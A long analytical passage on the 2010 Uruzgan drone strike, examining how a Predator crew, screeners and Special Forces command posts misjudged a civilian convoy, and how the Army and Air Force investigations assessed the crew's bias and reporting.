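At 0541, a minute after the screeners reported the man helping a child into the SUV, the pilot thought he saw people throw somebody into the back of the pickup. The sensor operator had seen two men wrestling. The pilot told his colleagues that the group was probably using human shields and then radioed the JTAC about the "potential use of human shields" without asking the screeners what they had seen.

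Gregory says it is impossible to know whether the crew had reinterpreted the help given to the child as a struggle. The screeners had located the child at a different vehicle, so the crew may well have seen something else. But more than thirty people had to fit into three vehicles, and passengers climbing into a crowded pickup in the dark might easily look as if they were wrestling.

The commander of the drone squadron told McHale by email that a report of human shields would make everyone more cautious about shooting. It might, because it implied that there could be innocent people aboard, but it also implied that the other passengers were the kind of people who take hostages. The captain inferred both from a few seconds of movement in a truck.

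Inferring that the people had posted lookouts was more reasonable, though frightened travellers would post them too. The problem was the pilot's wording. In the first few minutes he repeatedly told the JTAC that people were moving tactically, while the screeners described the same people as "adult males, standing and sitting". By 0525 he was reporting two lookouts and what "could be definite tactical movement with a commander overwatching". He later told McHale that moving tactically was the opposite of the "random manner" in which he would expect normal civilians to move. But civilians who are changing vehicles, keeping watch or waiting for a friend don't move at random either. If the pilot had passed on the screeners' plainer description, the captain could have decided for himself what it meant.

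When the passengers stopped to pray at 0617, the crew took it as confirmation. "This is definitely it, this is their force," the sensor operator said, and the mission intelligence coordinator predicted that they would do "something nefarious". The pilot told the JTAC by radio, in neutral terms, that about 20 people were praying outside the trucks.

The lead screener told investigators that the prayer was "very suspicious", because her team learned in training that insurgents pray before an attack. But this was the dawn prayer at its usual time, and devout travellers would have stopped for it too, though no doubt some insurgents do pray before attacks. Her training evidently hadn't taught her to consider how many other people did the same.

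The prayer stop was also the best chance anyone had to notice the women. According to Cockburn, all the adults got out, including six or seven women, and a survivor quoted on Geographical Imaginations remembered that "men and women" left the cars to pray. The sensor operator zoomed out to scan everybody and froze the picture for about ten seconds to provide a still image, which nobody seems to have used.

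Perhaps nobody could have recognised a woman in infrared at that hour, but then the screeners should have said that they could not tell men from women. Instead, the count that the pilot relayed at 0738 included "no females", and after the strike he cited it to a colleague who thought he could see burqas.

### Direction

The crew and the screeners could follow the vehicles' direction on a map without having to guess anyone's age or sex. After the prayer, the vehicles headed roughly west, while Khod lay to the south.

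The captain and the Predator crew blamed the F-15s for this change of direction, but it had begun before the jets arrived. In the transcript Holder reproduces, the sensor operator said at 0640 that the vehicles were going "kinda west" and attributed this to the road. The pilot then told the JTAC that the vehicles were following a ridgeline to the west. At 0641, according to Geographical Imaginations, the pilot relayed that the jets were still holding south of Firebase Tinsley, four minutes' flight away.

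At 0708 the JTAC said the vehicles might be flanking his force, or moving round to attack it from the side. The pilot replied that he couldn't yet tell whether they were flanking "or just trying to get out of the area". The sensor operator thought that people who wanted to get out would "go back home". The JTAC similarly told investigators later that the convoy could have prevented the attack by driving north. He was assuming that the passengers had come to fight, but they were on their way to the highway and had no reason to turn round.

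The screeners looked at the map and came to a different conclusion. At 0710 the lead screener and one of her video analysts agreed that the vehicles were heading west out of the area. She typed to the crew that it "looks like they are evading the area". The mission intelligence coordinator replied that they "may be flanking, too soon to tell right now". She believed the vehicles had already passed every road they could have used to flank the Americans and Afghans at Khod, and sent a second message saying they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking". He answered that the F-15s had spooked them. Even if that had been true, it would not have addressed her objection, because fighters frightened off by the jets would not be flanking anyone.

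According to Geographical Imaginations, the pilot in Nevada never passed the analyst's assessment to the JTAC. The JTAC already knew that the vehicles might be leaving, but he did not know that the analyst had tracked them on a map and had considered and rejected the flanking theory. She did not know that the pilot hadn't passed on her message, and the strike astonished her team.

One of the video analysts told McHale that the crew were "very quick to disregard our assessments" and that their desire to attack got in the way. The analyst said this after learning who had died, which may have made the complaint harsher, but much in the transcript supports it. At 0535 the sensor operator said the pickup would make "a beautiful target", and at 0659 the pilot said he couldn't wait until the attack happened.

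The pilot gave McHale's team another reason for treating the vehicles as a possible flanking force. He said it was "the most conservative call" because it was the safest one for the soldiers on the ground. A former brigade commander on the team objected that to him a conservative call meant not firing. The pilot's concern for the soldiers was probably sincere, and he preferred a mistake that did not leave them exposed. But without deciding who was right, he could have told the JTAC that the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving and that he himself was not sure.

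The crew kept looking for a turn towards Khod. At 0716 the pilot told the JTAC that they were coming up to a valley and would soon know whether the vehicles were turning south. A few minutes later he told his crew, "No? I can't tell!" At 0719 the mission intelligence coordinator suggested that the group had been scared off and had abandoned the attack, but he did not mention that the screeners also thought they were leaving. He dropped the idea as soon as the pilot asked again whether they were turning south, and the pilot told the JTAC that the road was "trending to the south". By 0722 the pilot was admitting that he really didn't know. The sensor operator then pointed out a road a mile or so ahead that might take the vehicles east through the ridges.

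On the investigators' map, Holder counts at least three roads back to Khod that the vehicles did not take. Each road they passed should have made the flanking theory less likely, but the crew had never said which one would settle the question, so they could always expect a turn at the next. At 0708 the JTAC had asked to know if the vehicles turned south. At 0806 the pilot promised to tell him "as soon as they break off to the east", which assumed that they would turn.

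At 0735, with the vehicles still stationary, the pilot told his crew that the only other explanation he could see was "the locals trying to get away", which was close to the truth. He added, "But I don't think so," and none of his colleagues took up the idea in the extracts that Swanson prints. Holder's statement that nobody in the transcript ever suggests that the passengers might not be insurgents is therefore slightly too strong.

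| Sign | Hostile reading | Civilian reading | Could it tell the two apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few possible rifles | An armed force | Travellers protecting themselves in Taliban country | Barely; rifles were common, and so few among so many men hardly suggested an attack |
| No rifles in view | Weapons under clothing or inside the vehicles | No weapons | Weakly, in favour of civilians, since even careful fighters would sometimes show one |
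| Small figures near an SUV | Teenage fighters, or hostages | Families with children | Yes, if anyone could establish that the children were very young |
| Dawn prayer | Preparation for an attack | The normal morning prayer | No; both groups would stop to pray |
| Men standing apart | Lookouts guarding a commander | Lookouts worried about the Taliban, or men relieving themselves | Hardly at all |
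| A supposed scuffle | Fighters seizing human shields | People squeezing into a crowded pickup | Not without a clearer view |
| Driving west, past the roads to Khod | A long flanking move | A roundabout route to the highway | Yes, and more clearly with every road they passed |

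## The doubts in the command posts and why they did not stop the strike

Two Special Forces headquarters in Afghanistan were also watching the Predator's video. Shortly before the strike, officers at Kandahar decided to have the vehicles stopped and searched, while the colonel in charge at Bagram was pressing for an attack. The ground force commander at Khod did not know about the Kandahar officers' decision or the colonel's push for an attack.

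### Kandahar overnight

Each headquarters had a battle captain, who kept the log, followed reports from teams in the field and arranged help for them. At Kandahar a major normally did this job at night, but he was away planning an offensive in Helmand. According to Geographical Imaginations, his replacement had been in the post for three weeks with little training, and the replacement's commander called him "barely adequate".

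The night battle captain acknowledged the reports from Khod with "Roger, copy", and looked at the video and the text chat from time to time. The log has an entry at 0536 for the report of 43 to 55 armed people, then nothing for two hours. During those two hours, the third vehicle joined the others, the passengers stopped to pray, and the convoy turned west.

All three of the more senior officers were asleep, although this was the most dangerous part of the night. The director of the operations centre said the situation met the conditions he had left for waking him. The battle captain told investigators he had seen no need to wake any of them. Neither he nor his counterpart at Bagram called a military lawyer.

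The ground force commander told investigators that he had felt unsupported. On his previous tour, he said, a battle captain would have phoned him to talk through what each of them was tracking. Such a call would have given him a second opinion from someone with the video and a map in front of him. He was also busy with the search, in which his men detained 70 people for questioning in the first two hours.

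### The lawyer's advice

The day battle captain came on shift at 0735. He had led a Special Forces team and had trained for the job since September. He needed 15 to 20 minutes to learn what was happening, partly from the man he was replacing, and he accepted that the people in the vehicles were probably hostile. But he could see from the video and the digital maps that they were driving away from Khod, and he had never known anyone to call an air strike in that situation. He opened McChrystal's tactical directive to find out when a strike was allowed. Still unsure, he went to fetch the headquarters' lawyer.

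The lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, had been in Afghanistan since January and had little experience of targeting. On his previous tour he had mostly defended soldiers at courts martial. He read a printout of the text chat on his way over, arrived shortly after 0800 and asked how far the vehicles were from the team. A sergeant measured the distance as 12.8 km in a straight line.

Cowan advised that there were not enough grounds for a strike. The vehicles were moving away, and he had seen nothing on the video to indicate "a hostile act or hostile intent". He gave little weight to a few rifles, because everybody in Afghanistan had one. He would have wanted to see a mortar, a mounted gun or a lot more rifles. He recommended a show of force to warn people off.

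The Predator crew in Nevada doubted the reports of children because they couldn't see any in the blurred picture. Cowan reasoned, as nobody in Nevada had, that if the screeners could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child was probably quite small. This assumed that the screeners were careful about identifying children, but he was right that there were small children among the passengers.

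His later testimony was muddled. When McHale's senior legal adviser questioned him, he said that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times", but also that he took "imminent" to mean immediate. Still, the plan his colleagues chose fits the cautious advice he remembered giving.

Cowan's role fits poorly with Holder's argument that a preoccupation with satisfying the rules kept people from asking who was in the vehicles. Cowan was also applying the rules, and doing so led him to measure the distance and think about the size of a child. The difference may be that the day battle captain had asked him whether a strike was allowed, while the JTAC had asked the Predator crew to find the weapons that would allow one.

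### Bagram's mistake about direction

Colonel Gus Benton commanded the headquarters at Bagram, one level above Kandahar. His night operations chief had woken him by telephone, and Benton remembered hearing that there was a "TIC", or troops in contact. If he remembered correctly, the request for aircraft in case of a fight had reached Bagram, too, as a report of a fight. He listened to the radio traffic for a while, then went to the operations centre and didn't wait for a briefing. "I just walked in and said 'Have we dropped?'" he told McHale.

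Benton's deputy, who had served in Uruzgan, said the ground force commander was right to let the vehicles come within sight of his men. Benton swore and left the room. At 0820 he called Kandahar and demanded to speak to the commander there, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit. Petit was still asleep, and the day battle captain had less than a minute to brief him on the way to the phone. Benton did not give him a direct order, but Petit understood that "his guidance was to put lethal fires on them".

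Benton told investigators that he had wanted to attack while the vehicles were on an empty road, before they reached the team. Striking on an empty road made some sense, because the tactical directive was particularly strict about strikes on homes. But the vehicles were not approaching the team. Benton had watched them moving on the screen and assumed they were getting nearer as time passed: "in my head they have gotten closer". He never looked at a map. When a colonel on McHale's team pointed out that an icon in the corner of the video showed the direction of travel, Benton said he had missed it.

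His night operations chief still insisted to McHale's team that the vehicles had ended up closer to Khod than they were when the gunship's crew first saw them. Every estimate of the final distance contradicts this, and Holder's is as high as 21 km.

This may have been carelessness more than bias, but a close-up of a truck on a dirt road doesn't show whether it is driving towards Khod or away from it, and Benton filled the gap with his existing belief that reinforcements were on their way. He also assumed that a Taliban leader on the US target list was aboard, and later admitted that he had no direct knowledge of one. He told investigators that distance didn't matter to him anyway, and one of McHale's legal advisers had to remind him that it affected whether a threat was imminent.

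Benton's call does not seem to have caused the strike. Petit listened, promised to call back once he had a proper briefing, and did not pass on Benton's view to anyone at Khod.

### The plan to stop and search

Petit said he was in "near panic" after the call, but he relaxed when his staff told him how far away the vehicles were. "We felt like we had time," he told McHale. Almost at once, a major called from a separate special operations unit at Kandahar that hunted named insurgent leaders and had been watching the same video. He offered to send Apache attack helicopters to force the vehicles to halt, if possible without firing, so that troops could search them and question the passengers.

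The day battle captain liked this idea, which was close to what Cowan had recommended. The officer who arranged air support preferred to keep following the vehicles with the Predator. He thought they were no longer manoeuvring, just travelling, and that the Americans would learn more by seeing where they went. Petit chose the search because he worried that the vehicles might reach a compound where he could no longer stop them.

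Either plan would have tested the belief about the convoy. A search would have found the women and children, and a longer watch would probably have shown the vehicles carrying on towards the highway. Stopping the vehicles could have been dangerous, since a frightened driver might have tried to flee the helicopters. But a mistake about who was inside would not have led directly to the vehicles' destruction.

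Nobody at Kandahar hurried to tell the ground force commander about their doubts, because they didn't think he was about to attack. As far as they knew, he was still waiting for the vehicles to come to him, and the air support officer thought the Kiowas were there for a possible battle in the village. The distance made the staff doubt the case for a strike, but it also made them feel they could take their time.

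### Why the ground force commander never heard

According to the published summary of McHale's report, quoted by Stars and Stripes, the command posts "failed to analyze the readily available information and communicate effectively" with the team's commander. This is a fair description of Bagram. At Kandahar, officers did analyse the information in the last hour but did not get the result to Khod.

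A video receiver might have helped the ground force commander. He said he left it behind because it was impractical, but Gregory (2015), in *Angry Eyes (1)*, quotes a different explanation: "There's one per base, and if it goes down you're out of luck". The picture would have been poor anyway, since another JTAC told investigators that reception was scratchy and kept cutting out, and that the portable model's screen became a mirror in sunlight. The equipment's text chat would have been more useful, because the commander could himself have read the screeners' messages that the vehicles were leaving.

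Kandahar could still reach the ground force commander by a roundabout route through Nevada, though someone at Khod would have to switch on a satellite phone. The first part of that route worked at 0658, when the Predator pilot passed on a message that the air support officer could hear the commander on the satellite radio but could not reply. Kandahar could probably have sent an instruction to hold fire and telephone back the same way, but there is no sign that anyone did.

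Staff at Kandahar knew that the commander on the ground had declared only a precautionary "AirTIC", so they did not start the set drill for a team actually under fire. That drill included clearing the main satellite channel for talking to him.

The ground force commander did not have to announce the strike. Special Forces teams had sometimes asked Petit for permission to hit a compound, and he had sometimes refused, but these vehicles were on an open road and the commander was claiming self-defence. Once aircraft arrived, they worked for the commander's JTAC inside a reserved block of airspace, so Kandahar no longer directed them. Such a block usually reached no more than 10 km from the team. The vehicles were already beyond that, but the air support officer was not concerned because he thought the helicopters were meant for Khod.

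The Predator crew knew more about the coming attack than the staff at Kandahar did. At 0818 the JTAC told the pilot that the helicopters might attack the vehicles and leave him a "clean-up shot". By 0835, in the transcript that Cockburn prints, the pilot was planning how to "watch this thing go down". His crew could have typed this to Kandahar, but the only advance notice anyone there remembered was a chat message, sent seconds before the missile hit, that the helicopters were clear to engage. According to Gregory, crews typed "KILLCHAIN" into the main chat room in the last moments before an attack to stop all other messages. This helped them concentrate but made a late objection from another headquarters less likely to get through.

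The ground force commander insisted that he had warned Kandahar by radio, but the day battle captain insisted that if such a report had come in, "we would have stopped that". Each had an interest in his own version. Kandahar's staff made the surviving transcripts, which stop too early to include any such report, and had also left a two-hour gap in the mission log. The lack of a recorded warning is therefore weak evidence that the commander never sent one.

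Cockburn writes that the first missile surprised most of the people watching, so if the report arrived, few of them can have heard or understood it. The commander also told Kandahar that the enemy was "enveloping" his force. He may have thought this made his intention obvious, but officers who could see the vehicles driving away did not take it as a warning of a strike.

### Who doubted and who didn't

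The views in this table come from interviews in McHale's file, as cited by Geographical Imaginations.

| Person | When they joined | What they had to go on | View before the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night battle captain, Kandahar | On duty overnight | Video, text chat, reports from Khod | Raised no objection |
| Air support officer, Kandahar | On duty overnight | Video, calls from the ground force commander | Just travelling; keep following |
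| Day battle captain, Kandahar | 0735 | Video, maps, a briefing from the night shift | Probably hostile, but unsure a strike was allowed |
| Lawyer, Kandahar | Shortly after 0800 | Video, printouts, measured distance | Not enough grounds to strike |
| Petit, Kandahar | About 0820 | Benton's call, then his staff's advice | Stop and search |
| Night operations chief, Bagram | On duty overnight | Video | Thought the vehicles were getting closer |
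| Benton's deputy, Bagram | Before Benton | Knowledge of Uruzgan | Let them come closer first |
| Benton, Bagram | Shortly before 0820 | Video, radio traffic, no map | Strike now |

Arriving late does not fully explain who had doubts. The day battle captain, the lawyer and Petit had all missed hours of talk about lookouts and hidden rifles, but Benton also arrived late, and he was the most eager for a strike. The air support officer and the lead screener in Florida had been on duty all night, and both came to think that the vehicles were not moving to attack.

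Knowledge of the vehicles' distance better explains why the two headquarters differed. The officers at Kandahar who knew that the vehicles were far away and getting farther doubted the need for a strike, while Benton and his night operations chief were wrong about which way the vehicles were heading. But the Predator crew also knew the distance and reported it to Khod, where the ground force commander interpreted the vehicles' roundabout route as part of an encirclement. He expected his men to come under attack, and nobody at Kandahar was in that position. Danger cannot explain Benton's judgment, however, because he was safe at Bagram.

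Eight people on one morning are too few to separate these influences. The lawyer, for example, arrived late, knew the measured distance, was in no danger and had the job of saying whether a strike was legal, and any of these might have made him cautious. The witnesses also described their doubts after learning that the dead were civilians, when having had doubts made them look better. The plan to send the Apaches is firmer evidence of doubt, because several officers said they had made it before the strike.

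People watching the same video disagreed about whether an attack was coming, so that belief did not follow from the pictures alone. But their doubts were mostly about whether and when to strike, and none of the eight is on record as suggesting beforehand that the passengers were ordinary civilians. Even the air support officer, who thought the passengers were just travelling, wanted to follow them partly to find out who they would "link up with".

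## What the Army and Air Force investigations found, and who disputes it

McChrystal ordered an investigation within hours of learning that civilians had died, and McHale's team flew from Kabul to Kandahar the next day. According to Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, the three-page order gave McHale 20 numbered questions to answer. Five senior officers helped him with subjects such as aviation and special operations, and he had five legal advisers and paralegals. Two days after the strike, the team was questioning survivors in hospital.

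The Army calls this kind of inquiry "informal", which means only that it gathers facts and has no accused person. Witnesses gave sworn statements, and investigators formally warned several of them that they were suspected of lying. McHale could make a finding if "a preponderance of the evidence" showed it was more likely to be true than not, a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires. Holder counts 57 interviews in the file, and the team built a timeline that ran 66 feet round the walls of a hangar.

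McHale submitted his report on 18 April 2010. McChrystal approved its findings on 21 May, and his headquarters published a redacted summary about a week later. The rest stayed secret for another year. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) requested the file under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the Pentagon refused. The ACLU's online catalogue entry *Uruzgan Investigation (Part 2 of 28)* (2011) gives the release date as 20 May 2011.

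The Pentagon released about 2,000 pages, many partly blacked out, and withheld at least 400 others. It had still not released the Predator's video when Gregory published his essay in 2020, so outsiders could not check what people said about the video against the video itself. Even so, the disclosure was unusually open. In 2014 Ben Emmerson, then the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, called McHale's report "a model of accountability and transparency".

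### What McHale found

McHale criticized the Predator crew most harshly. In passages quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he called their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and said they had "deprived the ground commander of vital information". He found that they had ignored or played down anything suggesting the convoy was not an attacking force. He attributed this to a "desire to go kinetic" (military slang for using lethal force), which he saw in several interviews and in the crew's own talk.

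McHale also thought the screeners' assessments could have prevented the strike if the crew had passed them on. That may be too confident, since the JTAC already knew that the vehicles might be carrying children and might be leaving.

McHale also blamed the command posts. According to the summary from U.S. Forces Afghanistan, the "poorly functioning" command posts failed to give the ground force commander the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat.

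He criticized the men at Khod less harshly. He found that the captain lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles, where they were and where they were going. But he praised the captain's "tactical patience" and said that the crew and the command posts had wasted the time it gave them. He also described the JTAC as "the most mature voice on the radio", which Holder finds telling because the JTAC had called the vehicles "bad" before the Predator arrived.

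According to Holder, McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, although he thought the strike went against the intention of McChrystal's tactical directive. The finding of no breach is hard to reconcile with his finding about the captain, since positive identification requires reasonable certainty about the target. The two findings are consistent if a commander's compliance with the rules depends on what other people have told him. In that case, a misinformed commander can lawfully order a strike that he could not have lawfully ordered with accurate information, which makes the quality of the reporting even more important.

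### Nineteen passages and a reply

After the crew's telephone interviews, the commander of the drone squadron called McHale's team because he feared they thought his people were "out to employ weapons no matter what". One of the investigators took him through the transcript. The investigator had found 19 passages that seemed to show "a predisposition or proclivity" to confirm the vehicles as a good target, and 13 in which the crew had altered the screeners' assessments accordingly. He said that until the strike, the crew had pushed back every time somebody described the vehicles as anything other than a target.

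The squadron commander replied that the crew had pushed back only among themselves. He attributed the pushback to their experience and their frustration with noncommittal screeners, and said the pilot had never let it affect what he told the JTAC. The lead screener did tell McHale that she had to be "100 per cent OK" with an assessment before making it, because any complaint from the Air Force would go to her employer. But the pilot's attitude did affect his radio calls. He described the children as only "possible", reported human shields without asking the screeners, and left out the screeners' view that the vehicles were leaving.

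The squadron commander made a better argument in two emails sent within four hours of each other. If his crew had been "leaning forward", he wrote, the JTAC "was already leaning extremely far forward" when they arrived, and "a predisposition to shoot" was clearest in the JTAC's radio calls. He was right that the JTAC was leaning forward first.

McHale was not persuaded. He blamed a "Top Gun" mentality at Creech. The phrase came from the safety observer, who had told the team that "everyone around here" wanted to use weapons against the enemy. The observer was speaking about the base in general and had joined the crew only shortly before the strike, so the remark is weak evidence about the people who had been watching since 0509.

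The transcript contains stronger evidence. As the vehicles struggled through a river at 0551, the pilot hoped the water would flood them and the passengers would have to "wait to get shot". But McHale's team never interviewed the mission intelligence coordinator or, it seems, either of the sensor operators. The squadron commander had said the sensor operators were spread over different shifts and that finding cover would take 48 hours. So McHale apparently reached his conclusion about the crew's motives after speaking to only one of the three people who spent the night on the mission.

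### The Air Force's answer

Because this was an Army investigation, McHale could criticise the Predator crew but could not recommend punishing them. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate the crew's conduct. In a statement on 2 June, the US Air Force (2010) quoted its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, as saying that "mistakes were made and findings need to be acted on". The Air Force also pointed out that its drone had not fired.

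Brigadier General Robert Otto completed the Air Force's assessment on 10 July 2010. The commander of the crew's own wing, which flew the Predators from Creech, had commissioned it. The Air Force released only five of the 38 pages and withheld all 16 on how the crew had conducted the mission.

In the released pages, which Gregory quotes in a note on Geographical Imaginations, Otto found "no resemblance to a 'Top Gun' mentality". He accepted that the crew's "faulty communications clouded the picture" and that their conduct of the mission was a factor in what happened. But he considered them otherwise professional and denied they had shown "an inappropriate bias to go kinetic". His reasons are presumably in the pages the Air Force withheld, so it is hard to give his denial much weight.

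The two generals agreed that the crew had reported badly, but disagreed about whether the crew had been too keen to fire. That is a different question from whether the crew showed confirmation bias. Neither the official summary of McHale's findings nor the passages that Gregory and Holder quote from the two inquiries use that term, so applying it to the crew is an interpretation of what the investigators found.

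Even if Otto is right that the crew were not unduly eager, they could still have misread the passengers because they trusted the JTAC's first judgment. A crew that badly wanted to fire could also have reported everything accurately and waited for permission.

The investigator who counted 19 passages came closest to describing confirmation bias, because he examined how the crew handled evidence. His count would be more convincing if he had also counted how they handled reports that pointed towards an attack. In one such comparison, the crew reacted differently to a possible rifle than to a possible child, which supports him.

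### Punishments and a banned term

McHale recommended reprimands or admonishments for three Army commanders and three staff officers. McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior ones. These were administrative measures, and the reprimands could go on the officers' permanent records after they had a chance to respond, while the admonishments would stay in a local file. Still, the Los Angeles Times noted that a reprimand usually ends an officer's career.

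In mid-March, while McHale was still investigating, McChrystal also moved to bring most special operations troops in Afghanistan under his direct control. They had previously reported through a separate chain of command. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, it was unclear whether the strike was the reason.

Most of the published recommendations were about training. Units preparing to deploy would get harder counterinsurgency exercises, case studies and standard terminology. A mobile team would visit command posts in Afghanistan to train their staff, including in how to identify and engage combatants under the rules. The units named in the report had to retrain in reporting civilian casualties, and McChrystal asked the Air Force for new guidance on using drones. McHale also objected to the "AirTIC", which he called an "improper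 declaration" because it could tie up aircraft that other troops needed. None of the recommendations listed by U.S. Forces Afghanistan assigned anyone to argue that the people on the screen might be civilians.

McHale also wanted the military to stop using the term "military-aged male". Senior Special Forces officers who read his draft objected, but he kept the recommendation and McChrystal agreed with it. In a passage quoted on Geographical Imaginations, McHale wrote that the term "implies that all adult males are combatants" and makes people less discerning when they identify targets. Later Army guidance similarly warned that the word "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent without good reason.

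Words like these matter when a commander can't see the video. A pilot who reports 21 "military-aged males" isn't saying whether they are fighters, but he makes it easier to think they are. A ban may not achieve much, though. The journalist Nick Turse found in 2013 that the term and the attitude behind it were still around, and the JTAC had called the vehicles "bad" without using any jargon.

In November 2011 General John Allen, by then the commander in Afghanistan, instructed his officers to presume that "every Afghan is a civilian unless otherwise apparent". Those watching the convoy near Khod had presumed that its passengers were combatants. Gregory asks what the passengers, who did not know that anyone was watching them, could have done to look civilian enough.

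### A belief the crew inherited

Gregory thinks McHale and the squadron commander were both partly right. In his account, by the time the Predator crew arrived, other people had already decided the vehicles were hostile and wanted to strike them. The crew accepted this view and then strengthened it.

The order of events supports him. The JTAC was already talking about tactical movement before the Predator crew found a vehicle, and the pilot's first report echoed him. The pilot later told McHale that the gunship's crew had started this kind of talk. In the exchanges Gregory quotes, the JTAC started it, but the pilot was right that he himself had not.

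An inherited belief also explains why people outside Nevada had the same suspicions. At 0546, soon after the screeners had reported children, the mission intelligence coordinator read out a chat message about the Kandahar headquarters, where somebody had apparently called the small figures "midgets". The remark may have been a joke, but it suggests that others besides the Predator crew resisted the idea that children were present. McHale's explanation, a culture of aggression at one base in Nevada, cannot account for that remark or for Benton's eagerness at Bagram.

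The screeners provide a partial test of Gregory's account. They could not hear the JTAC on the radio. They described the passengers more plainly than the pilot did and concluded that the vehicles were leaving. We would expect this difference if the JTAC's certainty was influencing those who heard it. But the screeners also had different training and a different job, so the comparison is only suggestive.

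Gregory is less sure how far the soldiers' past experience shaped the belief at Khod. According to interviews with coalition troops in Afghanistan that he cites on Geographical Imaginations, soldiers new to an area tended to read hostile intent into innocent behaviour, those near the end of a tour became less willing to take risks, and those who had recently lost comrades in places with heavy fighting responded more aggressively. Gregory calls the link to Khod conjectural. The findings seem to fit, since the JTAC was on his last mission and the captain's team had been in several recent fights, but they cover both newcomers and veterans and would have fitted almost any team.

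His account explains the crew's initial belief better than it explains why they kept it. They watched for more than three hours after hearing the JTAC's opinion, and for much of that time the vehicles were driving away. The case for a strike was also unsettled when they arrived, because the JTAC soon conceded that the rules did not allow one. The Predator crew themselves then reported human shields and a possible rifle. Confirmation bias explains why they held on to the belief, and it affects beliefs that came from someone else just as strongly.

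### A search for facts that would permit a strike

Holder thinks the crew and the JTAC were working to make a strike lawful, which better explains what they chose to look for. At 0526 the JTAC told the aircrews that, because the vehicles were so far from his force, "we are trying to work on justification". This is hard to read as an attempt to find out who the passengers were. The JTAC and the crew rarely discussed where the vehicles had come from or why anyone might be travelling that road, because the answers would not have helped to justify a strike.

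The rules were also less strict than they could have been. Gregory notes that the captain's team belonged to Operation Enduring Freedom, the American counter-terrorism mission, not to the NATO force that McChrystal also commanded. Human Rights Watch had reported in 2008 that the American mission's rules set a much lower threshold for lethal force and allowed "anticipatory self-defense".

Holder finds the same outlook among the investigators. They began almost every interview with questions about the rules of engagement. McHale condemned the pilot for changing the screeners' report of children, but gave no serious attention to the JTAC then asking whether the children were old enough to fight. This is a fair criticism of the report, although some investigators were sceptical in the interviews. One asked, "so what is 'imminent threat' again?" when the lieutenant leading the helicopters said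 the vehicles would have needed at least a couple of hours to reach Khod.

Holder's account explains the captain's actions less well. The captain had reported an encirclement before anyone found the vehicles, and he had reason to fear for his men. His timing was also odd if he mainly wanted to meet the conditions for a strike. By 0627 the crew had reported weapons, and the vehicles were still thought to be coming his way, yet he decided to let them get closer. He attacked more than two hours later, when they were much further away and a strike was harder to justify. He may have been waiting for the helicopters at first, but the delay makes more sense if he really believed that an attack was coming.

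If Holder is right about the others, some of McHale's remedies could backfire. Better training in how to identify combatants under the rules would have taught the Predator crew that carrying a rifle did not by itself make someone a combatant, but it might also have taught them what other signs to look for.

### Prejudice about Afghan men

Jamie Allinson's *The necropolitics of drones* (2015) is the most detailed study of the strike that Gregory knew of when he wrote his own. Allinson argues that the logic of necropolitics, the power to decide who may live and who must die, lay behind the label "military-aged male". In the words quoted on Geographical Imaginations, the label treats everyone in the category as if they "pose a lethal threat to be met with equally lethal violence".

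Allinson worked only from the cockpit transcript, which contains a good deal of support for this view. The pilot said that the men were hiding their weapons in their "man dresses". When the passengers prayed, the sensor operator said "that's what they do", apparently meaning the Taliban. The interviews provide more support. The JTAC told McHale that in such a poor area, people with vehicles were in his experience "well-off and supported by the Taliban or Taliban themselves", which would make almost anyone who drove there a suspect.

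Prejudice of this kind helps to explain why ordinary behaviour counted as evidence, but not why this convoy became a target. American crews must have watched many Afghan men driving and praying without attacking them. This convoy stood out because of the intercepts and the JTAC's early judgment.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the label itself triggered the mistake. Gregory notes that the Predator crew spoke of "individuals", "passengers" and "guys" until 0534, about 40 minutes after the JTAC had called the vehicles bad. The screeners also used the label, but they still concluded that the vehicles were leaving. The Afghan forces at Khod made the same mistake as the Americans, taking the convoy for Taliban reinforcements. Prejudice probably led the Americans to require less evidence before judging the convoy hostile, which would have made a bad first judgment harder to correct.

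### How much hindsight excuses

There is also a case that reasonable people could have made this error. The gunship's commander told McHale that without one source of information, he would not have considered such distant vehicles a threat. The source is redacted, but Gregory thinks it was probably the intercepts. Anyone who saw the passengers get back into their vehicles just as a Taliban commander was sending his men to Khod had some reason to be suspicious, even though the timing was a coincidence.

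Hindsight may also have changed what people saw in the video. In May 2010 the Wall Street Journal quoted an officer at headquarters in Kabul who had seen the Predator's video and thought there was "really not a lot of ambiguity" about the women getting in and out of the vehicles. Nobody is known to have reported a woman while watching it live before the strike. On Geographical Imaginations, Gregory suspects that officers at headquarters could see the women partly because they already knew about them. A general who watched 40 minutes of the video on the evening of the strike testified that he had seen burqas and children in the part recorded after the attack. McHale's team, unlike the crew, also knew about the women before watching the video.

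One way to allow for this is to ask which actions would have been mistakes even if the vehicles had been full of Taliban. It was reasonable to send a drone to look at them, and to wonder about men who seemed to be keeping watch. But whoever was inside, the pilot should have told the JTAC that the screeners thought the vehicles were leaving. He should have checked with the screeners before reporting human shields, and Benton should have looked at a map before pressing for a strike. They could have known all this at the time. All these mistakes made the vehicles look more dangerous, whereas carelessness alone would sometimes have made them look safer.

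The argument that the mistakes are clear only in hindsight is much stronger for the first hour than for the last two. The early suspicion rested on a real threat and a striking coincidence, but by the time the captain cleared the attack, the vehicles had passed several roads they could have taken back to Khod.

It is harder to say how unusual the Predator crew were. The rules for informal investigations prevented McHale from considering comparable incidents, and the Army does not compile 2,000 pages on strikes that kill their intended targets. If the vehicles had been carrying insurgents, the same remarks about hidden rifles and lookouts might have seemed like good instincts. Holder wants governments to publish transcripts and video from uneventful operations too, which would show whether crews usually talk like this and how often they are right.

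## The Kabul strike of August 2021

Eleven years after Uruzgan, an official American inquiry did name confirmation bias as a cause of a mistaken strike. On 29 August 2021 a Reaper, a larger successor to the Predator, fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard after drones had followed the car for about eight hours. The strike killed ten civilians, including the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer with Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid organisation. CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in war, lists the other dead as three of his children, a cousin, and five children aged seven or under.

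### The warnings and the car

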